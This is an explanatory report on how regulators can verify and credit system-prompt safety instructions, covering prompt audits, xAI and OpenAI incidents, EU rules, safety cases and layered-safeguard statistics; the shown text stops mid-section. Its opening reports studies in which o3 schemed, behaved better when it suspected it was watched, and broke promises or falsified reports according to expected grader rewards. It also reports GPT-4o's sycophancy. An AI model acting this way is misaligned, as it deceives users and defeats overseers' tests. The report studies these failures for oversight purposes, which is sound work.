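Training can improve a model's test results for reasons the developer didn't intend. In 2025 OpenAI worked with Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, on training against scheming, in which a model covertly withholds or distorts information. The rate of scheming fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini, according to eWeek's *AI Might 'Scheme' Less Thanks to This OpenAI Research*.

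That is roughly a thirtyfold reduction, and few published results for prompts come close. But some failures remained, and Futurism's *Coming Out of Alignment* quotes Apollo's view that the method was "not sufficient for future models". It also quotes o3's reasoning that "watchers might be reading these instructions". If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, the rate in ordinary use could be higher than 0.4%.

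*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study from Apollo and OpenAI, investigates a related problem. During reinforcement learning, a model could learn to do what its developer wants or what it expects the grader to reward. Both kinds of model behave identically as long as the grader rewards the right things, so ordinary tests can't tell them apart.

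To separate the two, the researchers changed what copies of a model "believed" by fine-tuning each on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and company leaders who want honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Each copy then faced a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish it only by breaking the promise.

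The test compared two versions of o3 from the same training run. The early version broke its promise 40% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and 24% when they described one that rewards honesty. For the late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern.

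These versions came from a run without safety training, so the percentages don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released. The beliefs were artificial, and the effect was weaker in some of the coding tests. But the researchers checked their method on models they had trained to please a grader, a user or the company's leaders, and it usually identified which of these a model had been trained to please.

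The late version's 9% is as worrying for a regulator as its 87%, because a developer that saw only the 9% might conclude that training had made the model honest, when its honesty depended largely on what it expected the grader to reward. Højmark and colleagues add that training against bad behaviour may teach a model only what graders reward in particular settings. They cite the 2025 scheming study, in which training carried over to new situations significantly less well when the model was more aware of its graders.

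Prompts have this problem too. A model could follow a safety instruction because it treats the instruction as a clue about what the grader will check. The researchers avoided stating the grader's preferences in the prompt partly because a capable model might recognise the statement as a test. Running a test with and without a system prompt instruction can show that the instruction changes behaviour in that test, but the change may be smaller when the model doesn't expect to be graded.

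### How do prompts, training and filters compare?

Prompts have practical advantages for regulators. An inspector can read a prompt's instructions, but can't find a trained refusal by reading billions of weights. A developer can also fix a prompt quickly, as Anthropic did on claude.ai in 2026 while it was still working on fixes in training. Correcting a mistake in pre-training data could mean retraining the model from scratch.

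System prompt instructions are also easier to test, because a tester can delete an instruction and compare the results. Measuring the effect of training requires the version of the model from before that training, which a developer may not have kept or may not want to share. A tester can switch a filter off or test it alone if the developer allows access.

| | Safety instruction | Training-level change | Filter |
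|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | Works only where the prompt includes it, and can fade in long contexts | Applies wherever the same weights run, but later training can weaken it | Works only where the provider runs it |
| Resistance to removal | None against whoever controls the prompt | Low for ordinary refusals if someone can fine-tune the model; much higher for knowledge the model never learned | High on the provider's servers; none for downloaded weights |
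| Readability | High, though the text shows only what the developer intended | Low, even if the developer publishes its training aims | High for simple rules; low for a trained classifier |
| Speed of repair | Fast to edit, but needs new tests | Slower, and slowest for changes to pre-training data | Fast for simple rules; slower for a classifier that needs retraining |
| Ease of testing | High: delete the instruction and run the test again | Low: needs a comparable model without the training | High with access: switch it off, or test it alone |

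## How can an auditor check which prompt is in use?

A developer's test results apply to the prompt it tested, so an auditor has to check whether customers get the same prompt. Two failures of xAI's Grok chatbot in 2025 show how quickly a live prompt can change.

### Two different failures at xAI

On 14 May 2025, the version of Grok that replies to posts on the social network X began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when answering unrelated questions. One user who asked about the baseball player Max Scherzer's salary got a discussion of the topic, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. The replies stopped within a few hours, but xAI took more than a day to explain them.

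In a statement that VentureBeat reproduces, xAI wrote that an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 that morning had directed the bot to give a specific response on a political topic. The change had bypassed xAI's review process for prompts. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* (2025) describes an earlier case in February, when an xAI co-founder blamed an employee for an unapproved edit after Grok briefly censored sources critical of Elon Musk and Donald Trump.

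xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and to add checks so that employees couldn't edit a prompt without review. It also promised a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

The bot failed again in July, for a different reason. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on the 7th, xAI updated code that feeds into the bot, and the update restored instructions the company had stopped using. The bot then praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot, according to a company statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025).

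xAI ran ablations to find the lines responsible. One told Grok that it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct. Another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and a third told it to reply like a human and "keep it engaging". xAI concluded that these lines had led the bot to set aside its core values and to echo hateful posts in the same thread.

The July statement describes a faulty update rather than an employee acting without permission, so the checks xAI promised in May might not have prevented it. In the *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), from Senator Hickenlooper's office, US lawmakers asked the company which checks it had introduced.

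By 15 July xAI had also edited Grok 4's prompts to fix two problems. When users asked for its surname, Grok 4 searched the web and found the "MechaHitler" meme. When they asked for its opinion, it looked up what Musk or xAI had said. Willison (2025) links to the two published edits, which tell the model to base its answers on its own analysis and not to trust outside sources about its identity. xAI later added "even when asked" to the identity instruction. The Decoder (2025) quotes a developer's comment in the prompt that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works".

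An auditor can learn a lot from such a public history, including that xAI regarded one of the edits as a stopgap. But a file on GitHub doesn't prove that xAI's servers use the same text.

### OpenAI's overnight repair

In April 2025, OpenAI edited GPT-4o's system prompt as a stopgap after an update made the model flatter users and encourage their anger and doubts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the timeline. The company finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April and had concluded by Sunday that the model was misbehaving. It changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours.

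The fault came from training. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. The prompt edit helped during the hours before OpenAI restored the old model, but the company gives no figure for how much flattery the edit removed.

An auditor who only read the old and new prompts could easily have misidentified the cause of the problem. An OpenAI employee, Aidan McLaughlin, initially wrote that the company had launched the update with a system message that had unintended effects. *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* (Willison, 2025) examines two leaked versions. The old one told the model to "match the user's vibe", while the new one told it to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". OpenAI later confirmed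 that the old instruction had not caused the problem.

A prompt edit takes effect without any training, which is why OpenAI could repair its product overnight and someone at xAI could break Grok before dawn. A rule that slowed every edit would also slow repairs, so regulators would do better to require a reliable record of each edit and a test soon after it.

### What would verification take?

A live system prompt often combines text from several sources. Software may assemble it for each request from a template, adding the date, a list of tools or notes about the user. One of Grok 4's published prompt files has the extension ".j2", which is used for a common template format. An auditor therefore has to trace the text from the approved file to the model's input.

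Version control software such as Git stores each version of a file with its author and date. An auditor can use it to compare the prompt used in the safety tests with the approved prompt on any later day. But the history covers only the files the developer keeps in it. In July 2025, a code update brought the old instructions into Grok, so someone checking only its main prompt file could have missed them.

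Deployment software can block any prompt change that a second person hasn't approved. A written policy requiring approval is weak evidence that nobody can get around it, since someone got around xAI's review process in May 2025. An auditor should ask who can change the live prompt, including through emergency accounts, and watch an engineer try to deploy a harmless edit without approval. For urgent repairs, the developer could let one person change the prompt alone and require a review the next day.

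The developer should log every deployment and record which prompt version the model received with each request. The people who edit prompts should not be able to alter these logs. If the log shows 41 deployments in three months and the approval system shows 39, the developer needs to explain the two that have no recorded approval.

**Cryptographic fingerprints.** A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a text of any length into a short string. The same text always gives the same string, while changing a single comma gives a completely different one. For each request, the developer's software could compute:

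f = H(s ‖ m ‖ c)

Here *H* is the hash function, *s* is the system prompt, *m* identifies the model version, *c* lists settings such as reasoning and filters, and ‖ means "joined to". The auditor computes *f* for the combination the developer tested and checks the log for requests with a different value.

The fingerprint should include the model version because training changed GPT-4o's behaviour. OpenAI says of evaluations that the setup around a model, which it calls the harness, can also change how well the system performs. Parts of the prompt that vary, such as the date, need separate treatment, or every fingerprint would differ. The developer should exclude as little as possible, since someone could hide an instruction in an excluded part.

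A fingerprint also lets a developer keep its prompt confidential. The developer can give the regulator the fingerprint on release day and reveal the text only if a dispute arises. The regulator can then use the fingerprint to confirm that the text is the original.

The developer's own software calculates the fingerprint, so a dishonest developer could log the approved fingerprint and send the model a different prompt. An auditor should therefore read the software's code and confirm that it hashes the text just before the model receives it. Some processors can also sign a statement of which code they are running, which makes this kind of cheating harder.

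**Spot checks.** An auditor can pick requests at random from the log and read the full prompt that went with each. Suppose a fault lasts 16 hours, as Grok's did in July, in a 30-day month with steady traffic. The chance that a sample of 100 requests includes at least one from those hours is:

1 − (1 − 16/720)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.89

That is a good chance of finding the fault, but perhaps weeks after it happened. Software that compares fingerprints automatically could raise an alarm at the first affected request.

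Auditors should also test the product through ordinary accounts, in case the log is incomplete. They can ask the model to repeat its prompt, but it may refuse or make one up, so the answer is only a clue.

Matching fingerprints show that the configuration is the same. If they differ, only a new test can show whether behaviour has changed too, and that test has to cover the relevant behaviour. OpenAI's standard evaluations of the April update generally looked good, but none of its release tests tracked flattery.

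### The same safety sentence with a different effect

Suppose version 12 is the approved prompt for the health chatbot that must refer users to a pharmacist instead of stating doses. Nurses complain that the bot is unhelpful, so in version 13 the product team leaves the sentence about doses unchanged but adds a line: "Give health professionals complete answers and do not send them elsewhere."

The company tests both versions, with and without the safety sentence, in 100 conversations with members of the public and 100 with users who claim to be nurses. These invented results show how many conversations in each group included a dose.

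| Prompt | Safety sentence | Members of the public | Users claiming to be nurses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 12 | Included | 5 | 7 |
| Version 12 | Removed | 40 | 44 |
| Version 13 | Included | 5 | 41 |
| Version 13 | Removed | 40 | 58 |

In version 12, the safety sentence prevents 37 disclosures to users who say they are nurses. In version 13 it prevents only 17, and the number of disclosures made with the sentence in place rises from 7 to 41. Anyone can claim to be a nurse, so the line added in version 13 gives every user a way around the rule.

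A program that searches the prompt for the safety sentence would find nothing wrong. The fingerprint would change, but it would also change if someone corrected a typo. A reviewer would see the new line but might reasonably consider it as harmless as "keep it engaging". A repeat test would miss the problem if it used only the conversations with the public. The company needs to keep its old test set and write new cases for each edit by considering who might benefit from the added words.

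### Is a prompt edit a "deliberate change to a model"?

Signatories of the EU's Code of Practice must give the AI Office their system prompt in the Model Report. Measure 7.6 requires them to update the report if they have reasonable grounds to believe that their justification for accepting a risk "has been materially undermined". They normally have a reasonable amount of time to do so, but if a "deliberate change to a model" triggers the update, they must complete a full risk assessment and the updated report before releasing the change.

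The measure doesn't mention prompt edits. A provider could argue that a new prompt changes only the product around the model, because the model itself changes only when its weights do. The wording partly supports this, because the measure lists changes in how a model is integrated into AI systems as a separate reason for an update.

The broader reading seems stronger. Samwald and colleagues list access to more tools and extra computing power at the time of use as examples of what can change a model's capabilities, propensities or affordances (what it is able to do in its setting), and neither changes the weights. Under one recital, the Code should also be interpreted in light of its purpose of reducing systemic risk. The glossary distinguishes model versions by their safety mitigations, so a provider that has claimed credit for an instruction can hardly say that deleting it leaves the model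 unchanged.

Even on that reading, most edits would not require an update, because they don't undermine the justification. Larkfield, the invented provider, stayed under its limit with the filter alone, so it might be able to delete the instruction without a new assessment, although its safety margin would shrink. If it had needed the instruction to stay under the limit, it would have to do the full assessment before deleting it.

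An urgent repair, such as the line OpenAI added to contain GPT-4o's misbehaviour, is different because the misbehaviour would have undermined the justification and the new line would be part of the response. The provider could probably deploy the line at once and update the report afterwards, since Measure 7.6 would otherwise delay the edits that reduce risk fastest.

The rule doesn't fit unauthorised or accidental edits well. An employee who secretly rewrites a prompt acts deliberately, but the company hasn't decided to change anything and can't assess a change it doesn't know about. The July failure at xAI was an accident. In such cases the ordinary deadline would probably apply, along with the Code's reporting rules if the result was a serious incident. Those rules require a root cause analysis that covers the inputs and any failed mitigations, which a provider would struggle to write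 without prompt logs.

A provider could also make 30 small edits, judge each one immaterial compared with the previous version, and end up with a prompt far from the one it reported. Signatories must normally update the reports for their most capable models every six months, but the changelog that Measure 7.6 requires covers changes to the report, not the prompt. The AI Office could ask providers to compare each new version with the last one they reported. Measure 1.2 already requires lighter tests at "trigger points" that the provider chooses, and a provider that relies on a prompt instruction could make every edit to that prompt a trigger point.

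### Chan's checks for the AI Office

Chan argues that the prompts providers submit must match those in use, because the Code defines a system prompt as text that the model actually receives. Chan suggests three ways for the AI Office to check:

- ask signatories whether the submitted prompts are up to date
- look for prompts that outsiders have extracted and published, while allowing for their unreliability
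- request documents describing how the provider prevents unauthorised changes

The first check depends on the provider being honest and knowing what its servers are running. Early on 14 May 2025, xAI could have given an honest answer that was wrong. The second check can work, as it did when outsiders saw GPT-4o's prompt change through leaks, but a leaked prompt may be incomplete or out of date.

The third is the most useful. Chan suggests that such controls could themselves count as safety mitigations, because without them someone could remove an instruction to refuse questions about chemical or biological weapons. But documents only show how a process should work, and xAI already had a process at the time of its May incident. Chan also appears to cite the July incident as an unauthorised change, although xAI attributed it to a code update. The AI Office should therefore ask about accidental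 changes too, and request deployment logs and fingerprints as well as descriptions of the process.

### Can assessors inside the companies see live prompts?

Outside testers usually test a model at only one point in time. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that, until recently, they often got access only to the final version, shortly before release. If the developer edits the system prompt the following week, the test results can't cover the new version.

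Other outsiders review documents. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, relied solely on Anthropic's internal report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had the right to veto the review but didn't redact anything.

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both began letting assessors work inside their companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team on 15 October. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions.

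This access might include live prompts. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) expects embedded evaluators to follow decisions about how the company builds and deploys its models, but says there are no standards yet for what information they should see. The term "employee-like" doesn't make clear whether live prompts are included, because many employees of a large company can't open its production logs. If METR's team can open Anthropic's logs, it could compare the prompts Anthropic publishes for its Claude apps with the text Anthropic's servers send.

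OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that chief executive Sam Altman had promised.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's list of what the assessors may receive, depending on the assessment. The list includes source code, models from different stages of training, and monitoring systems, but doesn't mention live system prompts. An assessor might find a prompt in the source code, but the initial work focuses on training and on OpenAI's internal use of its models. For example, METR is examining OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce's *Announcing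 an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a review of OpenAI's alignment tests.

Apollo's terms also show why an auditor needs logs. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer mentioned that someone had changed ChatGPT's prompt overnight, Apollo could use a deployment log to establish that independently. Without a log, Apollo would need OpenAI to confirm the change before publishing it, though it could report that OpenAI had declined to do so.

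Checking a prompt requires much less access than these pilots provide. An auditor needs to see the deployment log, the fingerprints, and a sample of assembled prompts with users' personal details removed. None of this exposes the weights or the training data. These checks could also continue after the assessors leave. Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks, and the one described in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lasts four months, but OpenAI can edit a prompt at any time after the pilots end.

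## What standard of proof should an instruction have to meet?

Once an auditor confirms that customers get the prompt the developer tested, a regulator still has to decide whether the tests prove enough. The developer can write a safety case, which makes a claim about risk and gives the argument, evidence and assumptions behind it. A good safety case also lists the conditions that would void it.

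### What reviewers found missing from DeepMind's safety case

In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, or covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. DeepMind argued that a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause such harm. It used tests to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities.

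Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, report what six reviewers found when they spent about a day a week on this case for three months. They considered it unusually explicit compared with most public safety arguments, but found several gaps:

- DeepMind did not define the system. The reviewers couldn't tell whether the "AI model" included its memory, tools and guardrails, or whether "internal deployment" meant DeepMind or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees.
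- DeepMind set no numerical target for reducing risk and did not define severe harm. The reviewers had to choose their own threshold of more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties.
- DeepMind gave no estimate of the residual risk.
- DeepMind expected the case to cover the model's immediate successors for four months, but named no measurable condition that would end it sooner.

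DeepMind may have some of this material internally, since the reviewers had little contact with the company. It was also unclear whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on a release or had published it only as research. The reviewers judged the case by the standard for a release decision, which a regulator would also need.

They also challenged the argument itself. In 2012, a faulty software update at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. That damage didn't require stealth, so a test showing that a model lacks stealth may prove less than DeepMind claimed. A case for a safety instruction could have the same flaw. For example, a company might show that its chatbot never states a drug dose when asked for one, but overlook that it repeats doses when it summarises a leaflet.

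### A safety case for one sentence

Developers can start from the AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, which describes five steps: state what the safeguards must achieve, list the safeguards, gather evidence, plan regular reassessments, and decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient. The institute also offers a template with questions for each step.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) presents a full safety case for a hypothetical AI assistant that could help novices cause large-scale harm. Testers try to get answers to a set of harmful requests, and the developer records how long they take to get past the safeguards. The developer then estimates how much time real wrongdoers would be willing to spend, and combines this with the testers' results to estimate the expected harm per year.

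Their argument depends on four assumptions that matter just as much for a system prompt. The test requests must represent what wrongdoers would ask, and the deployed safeguards must be at least as strong as the tested ones. The testers must be more capable than the wrongdoers, and the model must behave in the test as it does in real use.

The hypothetical developer uses refusal training, identity checks, filters, account bans, rewards for reported jailbreaks and rapid repairs, but no system prompt. The omission is weak evidence against prompts, because Clymer and colleagues say developers could choose other combinations. They also warn that their method is hard to apply when a few requests are enough to cause serious harm. A single wrong dose from a chatbot can do harm, so a safety case for an instruction about doses should focus on how often the instruction fails rather than how long it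 takes to defeat.

Suppose the health chatbot company switches to a newer model but keeps the instruction not to state doses. The old test results don't apply to the new model, so the company runs new tests and writes this short safety case. All the figures are hypothetical.

| Part of the case | What the company writes |
|---|---|
| System | Model version 4 with prompt version 20 and no filter, in the company's website chat only |
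| Claim | The chatbot states a prescription dose at most 10 times a day on average, within a limit of 20 |
| Argument | Users ask for a dose about 1,000 times a day, and the chatbot gives one at most 1% of the time |
| Evidence | Traffic logs; no doses in 300 test conversations; doses in 120 of the same 300 without the sentence |
| Assumptions | The tests resemble real conversations, the grader recognises doses written in words, and every live request includes the tested prompt |
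| Residual risk | Up to 10 doses a day, some of which could lead to an overdose |
| Conditions that void the case | A new model or prompt, more than 2,000 requests for a dose a day, a jailbreak that works, or more than 20 doses in a day's replies |

The 300 clean conversations are evidence about the whole product. The only evidence that the instruction itself helped comes from the ablation, in which the chatbot, without the instruction, gave a dose in 40% of the same conversations.

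### How much do 300 clean tests prove?

A chatbot that fails 1% of the time could still get through a short test without failing. If its true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence, the company sets this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

With 300 clean trials, the bound is about 1%. The table shows what the company could claim after different numbers of clean trials if users make 1,000 dangerous requests a day.

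| Trials without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures this would allow |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10 a day |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 a day |
| 1.1 million | 0.00027% | 1 a year |

A single failure in the 300 trials would raise the bound to about 1.6%, or 16 failures a day. The company couldn't then edit the prompt and report only the next clean run. It would have to test the new prompt on fresh conversations, because it may have tailored the edit to the conversation that failed.

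The trials must also be independent. Suppose the company wrote only 30 questions and asked each one ten times. If the model nearly always treats the same question the same way, the company has learned little more than it would from 30 trials, and the bound is close to 10%.

Most importantly, the bound holds only if the trials resemble real use. Suppose the company runs 3,000 clean trials with polite users and concludes that the chatbot will state at most one dose a day. But 5% of the real requests come from persistent users, and the instruction fails with them 10% of the time:

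1,000 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 5 failures a day

Failures with persistent users alone would put the overall failure rate at five times the company's bound. Running more trials with polite users would only make the company more confident in the wrong number. Its test would need to include persistent users in proportion to their share of actual users, or report a separate result for them. Adaptive testing can help find what such users might try, but its success rate isn't an estimate of the failure rate in ordinary use, because testers deliberately search for attacks that work.

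### What happens when two measures fail together?

Suppose the company adds a filter that scans replies for doses. It tests the instruction and the filter on 1,000 requests that the model always answers when neither is running. With the instruction alone, the chatbot still gives a dose for 100 requests, a failure rate of 10%. With the filter alone, 50 doses get through, a failure rate of 5%.

The company might multiply the two rates and conclude that only 0.5% of the requests would defeat both. This is correct if the failures are independent. But if every request that gets past the filter also defeats the instruction, 5% would defeat both.

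| Version tested | Doses if failures are independent | Doses if the same requests defeat both |
|---|---|---|
| Neither measure | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Instruction only | 100 | 100 |
| Filter only | 50 | 50 |
| Both measures | 5 | 50 |

The two columns differ only in the last row, so the company has to test both measures together to find out which column is right. If the combined result is 50, the instruction blocks 90% of the requests on its own but adds nothing once the filter is running. The *Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, explains that developers test measures individually to help locate a weak component, and together to get a clearer picture of the deployed system.

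Most real cases probably fall between these extremes. If *p₁* and *p₂* are the two failure rates and *ρ* is the correlation between the failures, the joint failure rate is:

P(both fail) = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

With the chatbot's figures, a correlation of only 0.2 gives a joint failure rate of about 1.8%, more than three times the rate the company would get by multiplying the individual failure rates.

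Multiplying failure rates can make a combination of weak measures look extremely safe. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives the example of ten safety techniques that each fail one time in ten. If their failures were independent, all ten would fail together once in ten billion times.

Experience with software suggests that independence is hard to achieve. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who compared programs that different people had written independently from the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have by chance, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the hard parts. It also describes a study by Nogueira and colleagues of programs written by 12 AI models. A majority vote among five programs improved reliability less than half as much as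 it would have if the programs had failed independently.

Safety measures for AI can also fail together, and how often they do depends on which two are paired. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested automated checks on 560 agent actions that the checks should have blocked. Two language models acting as judges each missed 10.5% of the actions. If their errors had been independent, they would both have missed the same actions about 1.1% of the time, but they did so 5.2% of the time. A set of fixed rules that missed 13.4% and a judge that missed 10.5% together missed only 1.3%, very close to the rate expected if their errors were independent.

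The fixed rules look for patterns in the text without using a language model, so the chatbot company might gain more by pairing its instruction with a simple program that looks for a number followed by "mg" than with another language model. Yang's results only suggest this, because none of the checks was a system prompt and no attacker adapted to them. A user could easily get past the simple program by asking the chatbot to spell out the number in the dose.

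Yang also found that improving one measure doesn't necessarily improve the stack. Adding rules for cloud services reduced the fixed rules' misses by 20%, but the rules caught no more of what a stack of three judges had missed. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026), a study that includes a safety system prompt, found that seven stacked safeguards did not fail independently.

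### How process-safety engineers limit credit

Engineers who design chemical plants use layer-of-protection analysis (LOPA) to decide how much credit to give alarms, valves and operators for reducing risk. They estimate how often something will go wrong and multiply that by the chance that each protective layer fails. They limit the credit for each layer so that the calculation doesn't produce unrealistically low risk estimates.

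*The Layer of Protection Analysis (LOPA) method* (Frederickson, 2002) reproduces an annex from a draft of the industry's international standard. Under this annex, an independent protection layer must reduce the risk at least tenfold and be available at least 90% of the time. It must also be specific to one hazard, independent of the other layers, dependable, and easy to check regularly.

The annex includes an example in which a reactor loses its cooling water about once every ten years. The plant's ordinary control system should then shut off the steam before pressure builds up. Staff have never seen the relevant part fail, but the analysts assume it fails one time in ten, because the draft allows no lower figure for this kind of system. With the other layers included, they estimate that a fire would happen once in ten million years.

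In a second scenario, a failure in the control system's own steam loop starts the accident. The analysts therefore give the control system no credit, which makes their estimate ten times higher. Likewise, a safety instruction can't count as protection when a jailbreak has made the model ignore its rules, because the instruction works only if the model follows it.

*Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, UK guidance from 2009, requires every layer of protection to be effective, independent and auditable. In a simple analysis, two layers that share a component, such as a sensor or an operator, count as one. By this rule, a safety instruction and the model's trained refusals would probably count as one layer because both depend on the same model. A filter that runs as a separate program could count as a second. The guidance also credits an operator's response to an alarm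 with reducing risk by at most a factor of ten if the alarm runs through the ordinary control system.

Engineers can lose even this limited credit if they don't maintain the layer. Two of the method's originators co-wrote *Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing LOPA* (Bridges, Dowell and Massello, 2026), which complains that companies take failure rates from published lists without checking that their own equipment performs as well. It argues that a company should claim a risk reduction for a layer only if it maintains the layer well enough to achieve that reduction, and that it must test the layer, keep records and have them audited.

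One of their examples is a pressure relief valve. Studies by several companies found that the valve itself failed 0.1% to 2% of the time. But workers had left a second valve next to it closed 1% to 4% of the time, despite a tag saying to keep it open, which could make the relief valve useless. An industry committee therefore decided that sites should assume a 10% failure rate until they either proved by independent audit that such mistakes were rare or installed something more reliable.

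A safety instruction can fail in much the same way. Suppose the chatbot's instruction fails 1% of the time when it is in the prompt, but a software fault leaves it out of 2% of requests. Without it, the chatbot gives a dose 40% of the time. The overall failure rate is:

0.98 × 0.01 + 0.02 × 0.40 ≈ 0.018

That is about 18 doses a day instead of 10, even though the instruction works just as well as in the tests. The company's safety case therefore needs evidence from deployment logs as well as test conversations.

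Bridges and colleagues have also seen companies divide one safety system into two on paper so they can multiply the failure rates and claim a lower risk. A developer could do the same by writing one rule in two parts of a prompt and counting it as two safeguards. Repeating a rule may help, but the developer would have to measure the effect instead of assuming that the two copies fail independently.

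The UK guidance prefers performance data from the actual site, or at least a similar one. For the chatbot, this would mean checking real conversations after release. If customers asked for a dose 1,000 times a day, three days without a failure would provide as many trials as the larger test, and the company would no longer have to assume that its test users resemble its customers. It would still need good evidence before release, because these data would come from people the chatbot might harm.

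### Four rules a regulator could adopt

A regulator could treat safety instructions in at least four ways. The table applies each approach to the original chatbot with no filter. The chatbot would state about 400 doses a day without the instruction, and the tests support a claim of no more than 10 with it. The company's limit is 20.

| Rule | Doses a day that the regulator assumes | Result |
|---|---|---|
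| Accept the prompt as disclosure only | No estimate from the prompt | The prompt does not affect the decision |
| Give the instruction no credit | 400 | Over the limit |
| Cap the credit, here at tenfold | 40 | Over the limit |
| Apply one performance test to every measure | Up to 10 | Within the limit |

### Disclosure only

Under this rule, a developer submits its system prompt as a record of what it wants the model to do, and the regulator draws no conclusions about risk from it. US federal procurement rules come closest to this approach, but they cover truthfulness and political neutrality rather than severe harm.

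A regulator with a small staff and no ability to run models can still apply the rule by collecting prompts, comparing them with reported incidents and asking a developer why its product did something the prompt forbids. The rule also avoids giving official approval to a measure that nobody has tested properly.

However, the rule would treat an instruction that prevents hundreds of harmful answers a day the same as one that does almost nothing. It would also give developers no reason to find out which kind they have.

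Disclosure makes testing possible, since outside evaluators need the exact wording of an instruction to run an ablation. This is a reason to combine disclosure with another rule, because a regulator deciding whether a model is safe enough still needs some way to judge the risk.

### No credit

A regulator could require developers to show that the risk is acceptable even without the instruction. OWASP takes nearly this position on critical security controls, as the 2012 European annex on medical devices did on warnings.

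This rule protects people if an instruction disappears, because the product must stay within the limit without it. It also pushes developers towards stronger measures, much as the hierarchy of controls in product safety law puts design ahead of warnings.

Its main drawback is that it excludes good evidence, such as the large gains from safety prompts in the *LongSafety* tests. The health chatbot company would have to retrain its model or add a filter even though its tests showed the product was within the limit, and neither change would necessarily be more reliable than the instruction.

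A defender of the rule could answer that developers could still use prompts as an extra safety margin, but couldn't count that margin when deciding whether to release a product. This reply is strong for catastrophic risks, where no realistic number of tests could show that an instruction is reliable enough. It is much weaker for a risk such as one-sided answers to policy questions, where the rule might keep a useful product off the market without making anyone safer.

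### Credit capped by severity

Under this rule, the regulator would accept a proven reduction in risk up to a ceiling that falls as the possible harm grows. It might set no ceiling for instructions against one-sided answers, cap the credit at a tenfold reduction for instructions about drug doses, and give no credit for instructions against helping with biological weapons. Process-safety engineers do something similar for chemical plants. They cap the credit for each type of protection layer, and the severity of the accident determines how much total risk reduction the plant needs.

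The case for a ceiling rests on the limits of testing. A developer that could tolerate only one failure a year would need over a million trials without a failure, and its testers might still miss an attack that a real user finds. Barrett and colleagues, writing about safety cases in general, draw on experience in other safety-critical industries to argue that tests of a model's behaviour can't by themselves justify a high-stakes release.

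The ceiling is hard to choose because a factor of ten reflects long experience with industrial equipment, and system prompts have no comparable failure records. According to 2016 slides from the UK's Health and Safety Laboratory, LOPA is also not well suited to complex systems, because dependent failures violate its assumptions. If the same requests defeat both the instruction and the filter, even crediting the instruction with a further tenfold risk reduction would be too generous.

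The regulator could largely fix that last problem by treating the ceiling as a maximum, not a standard allowance. The developer would still have to measure what the instruction adds while all its other safeguards are running, and an instruction that added nothing would get no allowance. The ceiling could start low and rise as regulators collect evidence from real products, as when the valve committee told sites to assume a 10% failure rate until they could prove a lower one.

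Even so, a ceiling would sometimes penalise careful developers. If the chatbot company ran 3,000 clean trials, its evidence would support a roughly 400-fold reduction for requests like those it tested, but the company could claim only a tenfold one. Such a ceiling is easier to justify when a failure could kill someone than when it would only annoy them.

### One performance test for every measure

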